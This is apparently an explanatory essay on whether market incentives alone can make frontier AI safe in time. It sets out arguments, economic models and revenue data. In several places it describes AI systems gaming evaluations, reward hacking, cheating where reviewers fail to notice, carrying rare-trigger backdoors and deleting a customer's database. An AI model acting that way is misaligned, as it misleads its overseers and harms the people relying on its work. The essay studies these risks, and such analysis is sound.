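# Can Economic Incentives Make AI Safe in Time?

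## What is being claimed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. They write text and computer code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI safety is research on how to keep such systems from doing serious harm. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI and do much of the safety research, partly because they believe it matters and partly because customers will not keep paying for a product that misbehaves.

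The market-sufficiency claim is that ordinary commercial pressure, with no special regulation or coordination, will produce enough safety progress before an unrecoverable catastrophe occurs. If this is true, governments can leave the problem to companies that want to sell working products. But a government that waits for the market and turns out to be wrong may never get the chance to correct its mistake.

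Specialists have not settled whether economic incentives can make AI safe in time. In August 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, called this one of the most important open questions in AI safety. A month later, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd describes the less worried view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who sees making AI follow instructions as an engineering challenge like any other. Todd grants that LeCun might be right, but doubts it.

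### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, are among the leading developers, and most other widely used models come from the United States or China. Developers charge for access to their models by subscription or by usage. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, with much of the growth coming from newer models and products for businesses. Anthropic depends on businesses even more than OpenAI does. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, counted nearly 2,000 customers that pay it $1 million or more a year, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly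 half of its first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Many customers pay by usage with no multiyear commitment, so they can leave soon after a model disappoints them. Anthropic's own computing contracts, worth almost $650 billion, run for years and include minimum payments.

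Some of the safety work at these companies has causes other than the market. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When such a company pays for research that no customer asked for, it may do so because of its charter or its staff's beliefs. Developers also have a personal interest in staying alive, which they would have even if they sold nothing. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it would look like a normal company.

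### The terms

An unrecoverable catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, after which nobody can apply the lessons learned. An airliner crash is terrible but recoverable, because investigators can find the fault and make the next aircraft safer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the impossible cases are unrecoverable. Experts disagree sharply about how likely they are. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior first. Others take the danger seriously. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least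 a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

Sufficient safety progress means enough knowledge and practice to keep the total risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe from AI below a stated level. The definition includes practice because a technique protects nobody if companies publish it but don't use it. It uses total risk because one careless developer can undo the care of the rest. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. People who argue about markets seldom name the level of risk they would accept, which probably explains some of their disagreement. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk needs much less from the market than someone who insists on one in a million.

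Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend. ("Try" describes what the system's behavior is directed at and doesn't imply that it has a mind.) Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition, which can also cover the values of a community or of society as a whole. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it is closer to what a customer buys. Alignment in this sense is only a part of safety, since a perfectly aligned system will help a user who intends harm unless its developer intended otherwise. A company also doesn't need perfect alignment to sell a system. "Good-enough alignment" means alignment that makes a system profitable to deploy but leaves a risk of catastrophe that society would not accept.

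An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. For example, when a bar plays loud music until two in the morning, the owner weighs revenue against wages and rent, and the customers weigh the evening against the price of the drinks, but neither counts the neighbors' lost sleep. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which harms the victims but not the seller or the user. Extinction would be the extreme case, since a company's owners would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

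The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system aligned. A company that holds back a finished model for three months of testing pays this tax in lost sales. Sometimes the tax is negative. If a new training method stops a coding assistant from claiming unfinished work is done, the assistant becomes both more honest and easier to sell. Techniques like this, which make a product both safer and better, are called alignment windfalls.

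### The four parts of the claim

The market-sufficiency claim consists of four statements, all of which must be true: an incentive for safety exists, it steers research to the right problems, the research is sufficient, and it is sufficient in time.

Few people deny that developers have an economic incentive to make AI safer in some respects. A firm will not give an AI system access to its accounts if the system deletes files or invents figures, and a developer that fixes those faults wins the contract. Fixing them is commercially useful safety work, meaning research or engineering that makes AI safer in some respect and that a company would pay for because it helps sales or avoids costs.

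Steering is more doubtful. Customers pay to fix the faults they can see, so steering works only if those faults are the dangerous ones or share a cause with them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this can fail. Researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing the evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A seller who looked only at customer satisfaction would have counted this as an improvement. The result resembles reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task by exploiting flaws in how people or programs grade it instead of doing what its developers intended.

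Well-aimed research can still fail. Drug companies have had strong commercial reasons to cure Alzheimer's disease for decades, and they have not done it. In AI, the particular worry is oversight. Developers can find a fault, fix it and check the result when a person can read and judge a record of what the system did. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this breaks down when systems are smarter than their overseers. The systems' actions may be too complex to follow, and their faults too subtle to catch. According to the essay, the models of the time had not yet reached that point. If so, the success of ordinary methods on those models is weak evidence that the same methods will be enough later. For the research to be sufficient, companies that did none of it must also adopt its results.

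The fourth part is about timing. In Todd's account of LeCun's position, engineers will eventually solve the problem. For most technologies that is good enough, because society survives the early failures and learns from them. With AI, the solution has to arrive before systems that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, or a visible, survivable incident has to give warning while there is still time to act. The commercial pressure that pays for safety work may also shorten the time available for it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors, and as a statement that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

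Because all four parts have to hold, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(claim) = P(incentive) × P(right problems) × P(enough) × P(in time)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier parts hold. Someone who gives each factor 80% gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so they think each part is likely but the whole claim is more likely false than true. At 95% each, the result is about 81%. The factors are not independent, since slow progress in AI capabilities, for example, would make it more likely both that the research is enough and that it comes in time.

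### Weaker claims that resemble it

Nearly everyone accepts the much smaller claim that markets produce some safety. Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk, but also find that AI systems are generally becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy. Both can be true, because systems can improve steadily and still be far from safe enough. An example of a company fixing a fault after complaints supports the smaller claim. To support the larger one, the example would also have to be relevant to catastrophic faults and the time left to fix them.

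A second, weaker claim is that markets plus regulation suffice. The line between the two claims needs some care, because no market works without law. The market-sufficiency claim takes as given the contract, tort and criminal law that already applies to AI companies. It excludes special regulation, such as new liability rules for AI, compulsory audits or compulsory insurance. It also excludes coordination, such as an agreement among companies to slow down together. Anthropic has called for something like this under the name of pacing the frontier, but on Mowshowitz's reading it will do most of this only if the whole industry joins. Several jurisdictions have begun to turn safety practices into legal duties, so the market can no longer be tested on its own, and a defender of the market-sufficiency claim now has to argue that those duties are unnecessary.

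The claim could also be true without markets contributing anything. If AI cannot cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, the risk is already below any threshold one might set, and no further progress is needed. The version worth debating is that the danger is real and commercial pressure removes it.

### Where the claim sits among the "default" theses

People who discuss AI safety use "alignment by default" to mean that roughly the effort society would make anyway will solve the alignment problem. The phrase covers three theses, listed below from strongest to weakest.

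| Thesis | What is enough | What is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Default techniques | Ordinary training, such as careful labeling of data and help from earlier AI models | Any special alignment technique |
| Default market | Competition to sell useful, reliable and harmless products | Government intervention |
| Default government | Familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits | Unprecedented governance or coordination |

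Anyone who rejects all three theses believes the world needs something more unusual. The market-sufficiency claim is the second thesis with a deadline and a level of risk added. It differs from the first thesis in cases where ordinary training falls short and companies have to find something better because buyers demand it. The first two theses are hard to separate in practice, since companies developed many of today's ordinary techniques to sell products.

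The claim that alignment is easy belongs with the first thesis. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay from November 2025, argues that existing models have shown no real inclination to take over, even though their training data contains many stories about it, and that there is no reason to expect them to suddenly start. If this argument is right, the market does not need to discover a solution. The market-sufficiency claim is weaker in that respect, because it allows alignment to be hard as long as money can buy the solution.

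In another respect, the market-sufficiency claim is stronger than "alignment is easy", which is only about a technical problem. The market-sufficiency claim also requires every company to apply the solution, even those in a hurry, and it covers the remaining dangers, including users who intend harm. In *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, a short note on the alignment tax, the researcher Vivek Hebbar separates the possible positions. One is that "alignment isn't hard, the problem is incentives and competitiveness". Someone with this view accepts that alignment is easy but can still reject the market-sufficiency claim. A second position is that alignment is unsolved, that solving it is mostly a single discrete step, and that taxes and competition are not central. The market-sufficiency claim then depends mainly on whether companies will pay for the discovery. The third position is that the world must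 solve alignment and must also either get the tax very low or coordinate. Since the market-sufficiency claim rules out coordination, anyone who holds both views is relying on a very low tax.

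## The case that profit will pay for enough safety

Few people argue that markets alone will make AI safe enough. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who sees AI as a "normal technology", comes fairly close, though he also includes regulation. In remarks that the technology publisher O'Reilly printed, he said that AI safety needs no extraordinary steps such as a pause, because it is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". The strongest case for markets alone therefore draws on several people, each of whom describes one way that profit pays for safety, though most of them also want something besides markets.

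### Customers won't buy a system that ignores instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by writing and running code. An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's because the agent acts before anyone reads its output. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. A developer has to prevent such failures before it can earn much from its agents.

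Anthropic's executives describe their own sales this way. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) quotes Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of business in the Americas, on what buyers want to know: "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" A manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that finance and health care customers had pushed his company toward Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure than the competition. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Anthropic's president: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks selling to businesses creates a better incentive than selling to consumers. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising, and then they profit from making their products addictive.

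An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* calls misbehaving AI an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. Misbehavior can cost a developer money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower deployment and lost trust, so even shareholders who never think about extinction have a reason to want it fixed.

Anthropic's success fits this account but doesn't prove it, because sales figures don't show whether customers paid for safety or for performance. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025 put Anthropic slightly ahead in revenue from businesses that build on their models, $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion, although OpenAI was much larger overall. Kahn attributes the lead largely to Claude's performance at work that businesses care about, above all coding. The design company Figma, for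 instance, chose Claude for one of its products because it wrote better code.

### Longer tasks make alignment worth more

The incentive grows as agents take on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one error spoils the result. It will finish a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time on the longer task, the developer has to cut the error rate to about 0.1% per step. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so their success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

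Long tasks are also harder to check. Someone can review a short program, but nobody will read 100,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight. A customer who can't check the work has to trust the system that did it. At that point, making the system more capable adds little value unless it also becomes more trustworthy, so alignment becomes the main limit on revenue.

Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* made a bolder version of this argument in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner asks whether a company could deploy a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He thinks the press, employees, company boards and the national security establishment would get in the way. He compares this to covid, when American society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February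 2020 but went into lockdown a few weeks later. He expects the reaction to AGI to be clumsy but intense, which would reward a company whose alignment method convinced nearly everyone. Even if the reaction would be a big barrier in only half of all possible futures, alignment would be extremely valuable.

A company could face the same barrier even if extinction weren't a concern, because it would struggle to deploy a superhuman model across the economy if it couldn't ensure that the model obeyed the law. The Center for AI Policy's *You can't win the AI arms race without better alignment* later used this argument to advise the United States that it gains nothing from winning a race to build AI that won't loyally pursue its goals.

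Much of the pressure in Aschenbrenner's essay comes from governments. He compares AGI to a new drug that needs official approval, which supports regulated markets more than markets alone. Public warnings have also done little to stop sales so far. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Businesses kept buying Claude. Aschenbrenner could reply that few people think current models carry anything like a 10% risk, but then his argument depends on people recognizing the dangerous model when it arrives. He admits the response might be totally ineffectual. In 2023 he also thought companies were not on track to align superhuman systems, although he considered the problem solvable.

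### Alignment windfalls

Alignment windfalls are safety advances that also make products better, so competition doesn't squeeze them out as it would if they made products worse. The best-known one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers well.

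RLHF began as an alignment technique. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated that it accounted for 5–20% of the total cost of GPT-3 Instruct, one of the first models trained this way. It paid for itself because it made models more pleasant to talk to, better at following requests and less likely to produce something appalling. An early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful at one point suggested to an outside tester that targeted assassination was the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, and it used RLHF to train such behavior out of the one it released.

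*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio, argues that virtually all the leading developers use RLHF, or a variant in which AI models supply the feedback, because they couldn't compete otherwise, whatever they think about alignment. It predicts that other alignment techniques will follow the path of solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, moved to renewable energy in 2015 because its costs were lower and more stable.

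AE Studio supports the comparison with ten research results. In one, researchers trained models to criticize wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones. After about an hour of training on 50,000 examples, the models did as well at mathematics as others trained on far more data. In another, Meta researchers built Shepherd, a small model designed to find errors in other models' answers. Human judges preferred its criticism to that of much larger models.

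Most of the ten results concern accuracy, usually on mathematical or factual questions. They are good evidence that better feedback makes models more competent, but much weaker evidence that it makes powerful models less dangerous. AE Studio concedes that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", and that more capable models have more ways to get around human oversight. The solar comparison also doesn't show that profit alone is enough, because the essay itself says policy support helped bring the price down. AE Studio wants the government to fund alignment research as well.

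How much windfalls strengthen the case depends on how many exist and whether companies find them. One workable test for a windfall is whether a company expects the technique both to help align far more powerful AI and to raise its own profits within three to twelve months. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may pass this test, because tools that could expose deception also help engineers find ordinary bugs. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, breaks research tasks into small steps that people can inspect. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they pay for the transparency.

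Other safety techniques are not profitable. For example, companies gain little from detecting a model that behaves well until it meets a rare trigger, because few customers will ever encounter the trigger. Companies also choose only among the techniques they know about, and startups in particular seldom look more than a few months ahead. A profitable technique that takes five years of research to discover may therefore stay undiscovered.

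### Money, computing power and users

Companies can also do safety research on a scale that charities can't match. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* puts venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. The startup Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, which is about 700 times what Flapping Airplanes raised in that round.

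This money will matter more if AI does more of the safety research itself. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay from a member of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, predicts that an organization could spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. That work could include running tests or attacking models to find weaknesses. Investors may provide such sums more readily and quickly than donors.

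Selling AI also gives companies real cases of misuse to study, which researchers without customers would not have. Kahn describes a team at Anthropic that investigates people whose requests look suspicious. It caught Chinese hackers using Claude to get into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get jobs at American companies. Revenue also provides feedback. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, points out that researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem, while a company finds out fairly soon if nobody wants its product.

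Both essays argue for more companies that sell safety products and services. BlueDot suggests guardrails that check a model's behavior as it runs, tools that catch misuse, independent audits and insurance linked to safety. It compares AI to card payments, where a purchase passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and each of them can stop a fraud. Some of these businesses already exist. Goodfire, for instance, builds interpretability tools, and Gray Swan tests how well models resist attack.

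The Apollo essay suggests that safety could become a huge market, as computer security did. Security makes up about 5–10% of the information technology market. The same share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be $1.3–2.7 billion. The essay adds that the share could be much lower, for instance if alignment is easy and leaves few problems to solve.

All of this helps against catastrophe only if what companies learn from making today's products safe also works on far more capable systems. The Apollo essay calls this assumption "very load-bearing" and gives two reasons to expect it to hold: AI that can automate research will probably be a scaled-up version of current models, and some tools depend little on how a model works. For example, access controls that keep a dishonest employee away from sensitive files can also keep out a misaligned AI.

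Where there is no transfer, selling products can do harm. A company that tests models for safety may switch to testing their abilities if developers pay more for that. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* worried that a good monitor would make unreliable AI easier to sell, and so make building more powerful models more profitable. The essay's author replied that monitors were unlikely to advance the frontier and that their benefits outweighed the risk.

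Neither essay claims that ordinary profit-seeking is enough. BlueDot writes that "Markets are terrible at pricing safety". The Apollo essay argues that purely commercial companies would arrive too late, because somebody has to prepare for the worst risks before any customer has experienced them. Both call for founders who care about catastrophe and use the market to pay for their work. If they are right, some of the necessary work depends on people who are motivated by more than profit.

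### Self-preservation and the race to the top

The people who run AI companies would die in an extinction too, along with their families and shareholders, so even a completely selfish company has a reason to be careful. But that reason is small compared with the harm. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Together they would pay $500 million, less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the same price per person, avoiding that risk for all 8 billion people would be worth $800 trillion. Fear of dying also gives a company little reason to hold back if a rival seems likely to build the same system anyway.

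The race to the top is a strategy in which a careful company stays at the frontier and shows that customers and recruits prefer the way it works, so that its rivals have a commercial reason to copy it. It is the opposite of the race to the bottom that people often fear, in which every company cuts its precautions to keep up with the least careful one. Anthropic is the main example of this strategy, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* presents the company as a bet that safety can win in the market. Dario Amodei had worried, while at OpenAI, that market incentives could undermine safety.

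Anthropic's competitors have copied some of its safety practices. Anthropic pioneered constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles and uses feedback from AI in place of some human feedback. Training with AI feedback is now common among its competitors. Anthropic also published a policy in 2023 on the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies of their own. Recruitment probably encouraged the copying, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and many would choose the more responsible of two similar employers. But governments and the press were also paying attention by then, so it's hard to say how much of the copying had commercial motives.

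Rivals can copy a safety technique only if they know about it. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, and BlueDot cites an estimate that this saved a million lives. An AI company might do the same with a safety technique. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on alignment being worth a lot of money, and he wonders in a footnote whether companies would then keep their methods as trade secrets. A company has more reason to hide a technique if it helps the company win customers.

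The strategy also works best for precautions that are cheap or help to sell the product. A company that stopped training new models for a year would lose customers, and with them its influence on the rest of the industry. Even a modestly higher price could drive customers away. Kahn found that most businesses would pay extra for slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. But rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and buyers may become less willing to pay extra as the performance gap narrows.

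### A formal model of the incentive

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates the level of safety that profit-seeking companies would choose in a simplified market. One provider owns an AI model, and several competing firms use it to lower their costs. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Sometimes the chatbot causes an accident, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, and the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The provider doesn't pay for accidents directly.

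The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

At each stage the companies maximize their own profit, and they foresee what the others will do at the later stages. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

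c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

In this formula, a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents add when training falls short of that. The firm's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it is less relevant to the firm's particular business. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own. The exponent β describes how easily the model learns to be safe. Halving the cost of accidents takes twice as much data if β is 1 and four times as much if β is 0.5. Tsoy bases this curve on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

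A firm adds data until one more example would cost as much as it saves. The total it aims for is:

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of one example, and A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost. If accidents become twice as expensive and β is 1, the firm wants √2 times as much data, or 41% more, and its accident rate falls by 29%. If the provider has already supplied part of the total, the firm adds only the rest. The provider's work can therefore replace some of the firm's, but it never lowers overall safety.

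Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so much of its gain comes from business they lose. For five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas with β at 1 give about 53% more safety data than the firms would choose if they coordinated. Competition here raises safety instead of causing a race to the bottom. But in a more crowded market each firm earns less, and so has less reason to invest.

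The provider may invest too little in safety because it profits from it only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what each firm saves. Suppose it gets half, charges by subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately. Charging by usage, as frontier developers often do, makes the provider invest even less. But its data helps every firm that uses the model, so its incentive to invest grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, it may do all the safety training itself.

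Tsoy also finds that with several providers, investment stays the same and only the fees fall, provided that switching is hard for customers. If customers could switch freely, the providers would undercut each other until none could recover its costs. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment, so the assumption that switching is hard may not fit the frontier well.

The model gives a precise reason to expect selfish companies to reduce ordinary accidents even without a regulator. But the paper covers only "lower-impact errors that can be described by neural scaling laws, not catastrophic risks". It also assumes that AI doesn't disrupt the market so much that one firm can drive out the rest. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although an appendix adds it.

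Catastrophic risk would be difficult to add to the model, because the incentive depends on firms paying for their accidents. An unrecoverable catastrophe happens at most once, and afterward there may be no firm left to pay, so its cost barely affects b. The curve is also a poor guide to very small risks. Cutting a risk from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10,000 times as much data if β is 1, and 100 million times as much if β is 0.5. A firm that loses money only to ordinary accidents would stop collecting data long before that.

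### What the case needs to reach catastrophic risk

The argument that profit will pay for enough safety extends to catastrophe only if the faults customers pay to fix share causes with the faults that could end human control. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why this is uncertain. It made models more obedient and less offensive, but it rewards whatever evaluators approve of, including wrong answers that sound convincing.

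Demand for safety also has to continue after AI is aligned well enough for customers. A bank that loses $1 million a year to an agent's errors will pay up to $1 million a year to eliminate them. It won't pay to reduce the risk of extinction from one in a thousand to one in a million, because it can't observe the difference and would get almost none of the benefit. Someone else would have to demand that reduction, and Aschenbrenner's answer is that the public would. Without new regulation, the public can act only through boycotts, employees, investors and the existing courts.

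The incentive must also work inside the companies. The arguments about sales apply only when a product reaches a buyer, but a developer can use a model for its own AI research without selling it. The developer wants that model to work, but it may be less cautious than a bank would be because it is in a hurry and only its own staff can object. If a model can do irreversible harm during training or internal use, a bottleneck on sales comes too late to prevent it.

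Finally, the market has to develop quickly. Solar power took about half a century to become cheap, even with government help. The Apollo essay makes a hopeful case for safety products, and judges that people could already create a market for them, but that it would take years to appear on its own.

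## The case that this is almost certainly false

Customers stop paying for better alignment once fixing the remaining errors would cost them more than the errors do. In 2020 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, used this point against people who expected economic incentives to solve alignment because nobody would want to deploy a system that doesn't do what they ask. Krueger replied that they were treating alignment as all or nothing, when it is a matter of degree.

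### Krueger's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The economic argument is right about good-enough alignment. Companies need that much before they can profit from a system, so they will pay for it.
2. Good-enough alignment suits the company but not humanity, because the company bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies.
3. Researchers will achieve good-enough alignment before they achieve alignment that is safe enough for humanity.
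4. Many companies will therefore deploy systems that benefit them but still carry an unacceptable risk of extinction.
5. Unless alignment techniques then improve quickly, the world will go through a period of higher risk.

On this account, the danger rises after the market has got what it wanted.

The first step is partly true by definition, because good-enough alignment just means alignment that makes a system profitable to deploy. The empirical part is that badly aligned systems lose money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes a way that prices could restrain such systems without a regulator. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent splits the capacity between useful work, a, and an unauthorized task, b, such as passing a performance test without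 doing the job. It chooses the split that maximizes:

J = m × Π(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, ψ is the weight the agent gives to the fake achievement, and b₀ sets how quickly extra cheating loses its appeal. The factor m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits all firms at once. When agents cheat more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to cheat less. This effect exists only under the model's assumption that agents care somewhat about profit.

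The second step is the best supported, since it applies the ordinary economics of externalities. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking power from humanity, and cares about this. But one case makes almost no difference to that, so the client hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

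In Pinter's model, the shared risk also makes prices less effective at restraining cheating. The chance of disaster, q, grows with the total amount of cheating, but each firm takes it as given. If a disaster leaves a fraction ρ of output, the expected share of output that survives is m = 1 − q + ρq. With q at 20% and ρ at one half, m is 0.9, so the agent's reward for useful work falls by 10% while its reward for cheating stays the same. This encourages more cheating, which raises the risk further, and the economy can get stuck in a high-cheating state. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates put the economy in a low-cheating state "for now". Those values are guesses, and a disaster in the model destroys only part of one period's output, so the result is weak evidence about extinction.

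These poor incentives would do no harm if fixing ordinary errors also removed the catastrophic ones. Whether it does depends on the third step, an empirical forecast. In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, written in 2017 or earlier, Krueger explained why good-enough alignment might come first. He imagined a household robot that does its job well but has a 1 in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would probably pass a year of safety tests (the chance is about 73%), but on average it would turn on its owners after about three years. If a company sold 1,000 of these robots, the first attempt would come after 28 hours on average. Testing can't easily rule out such rare failures. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million robot-years, a company would need about three million robot-years without a failure, which it could get only by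 selling the robots.

The example shows that a gap between profitable AI and safe AI is possible, but it assumes the gap instead of giving evidence for it. Real systems might show related, smaller faults first, and a household robot that tried to take over the world would fail and alert everyone. The gap might also not exist. If alignment depends on a single discovery, a possibility Hebbar raised, companies would get good-enough alignment and safe alignment at the same time.

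The first half of the third step has arguably come true. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for his colleagues in 2025, that he considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He remains very worried about future models because he thinks developers have faced only the easy versions of the hard problems.

The fourth step is a prediction about how developers will behave. AI Impacts describes a developer who thinks a new model has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. If the developer values humanity's future at ten times their own career, the risk is as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career. They would lose more than that by canceling the project, so they go ahead, even without pressure from a rival. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread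 over many people or hard to trace.

The public reaction Aschenbrenner expects would stop such a launch only if people recognized the danger. Krueger's robot looks like a good product, so people would have no reason to object.

The fifth step follows from the others only when stated with its condition. If safety techniques catch up within months, the period of higher risk is short. Krueger did not estimate how long that period would last.

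### Systems that only look safe

Krueger assumes that customers at least get the alignment they pay for, but they may not. Buyers can judge a system only by what it appears to do, so companies have a commercial reason to make systems that appear to do what users want. When buyers can't check the work, a system can appear to do what they want without actually doing it. The essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe of this kind, in which machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure" while everything else gets worse.

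Fixing visible faults can make this worse. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and reviewers catch half of the cheating. The company penalizes the model for every case the reviewers catch, until they find no more. Its records would then look the same whether the model had stopped cheating or still cheated on the 5% of tasks where reviewers don't notice. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in comments on slow takeoff, the idea that AI will become powerful gradually. If each round of fixes also selects for faults that are harder to see, the extra time that slow takeoff gives developers to fix faults will help less than many people expect.

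This argument shows that a falling number of incidents is ambiguous, but not that hiding is the more likely explanation. A model can also learn from the penalties to do the task properly, which may be easier to learn than an elaborate policy of cheating only when nobody is looking. Experiments have produced examples of both outcomes.

Developers may also be able to look for hidden faults directly. Hubinger expects that judging models by their behavior will get harder as they become more capable, but he sees no similar reason why examining their internal workings must get harder. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test. If such inspection becomes reliable, the concealment argument will be much weaker. But the market would still have to pay for the inspection, and customers who are happy with a model's visible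 behavior have little reason to ask for it.

### Karnofsky's story

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, combined these ideas into a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published in January 2023. It begins with customer service AI systems that give false information about products, help people do illegal things and insult customers. Companies train the systems against this behavior, and the problems become much less common. Some people celebrate because "the market takes care of it".

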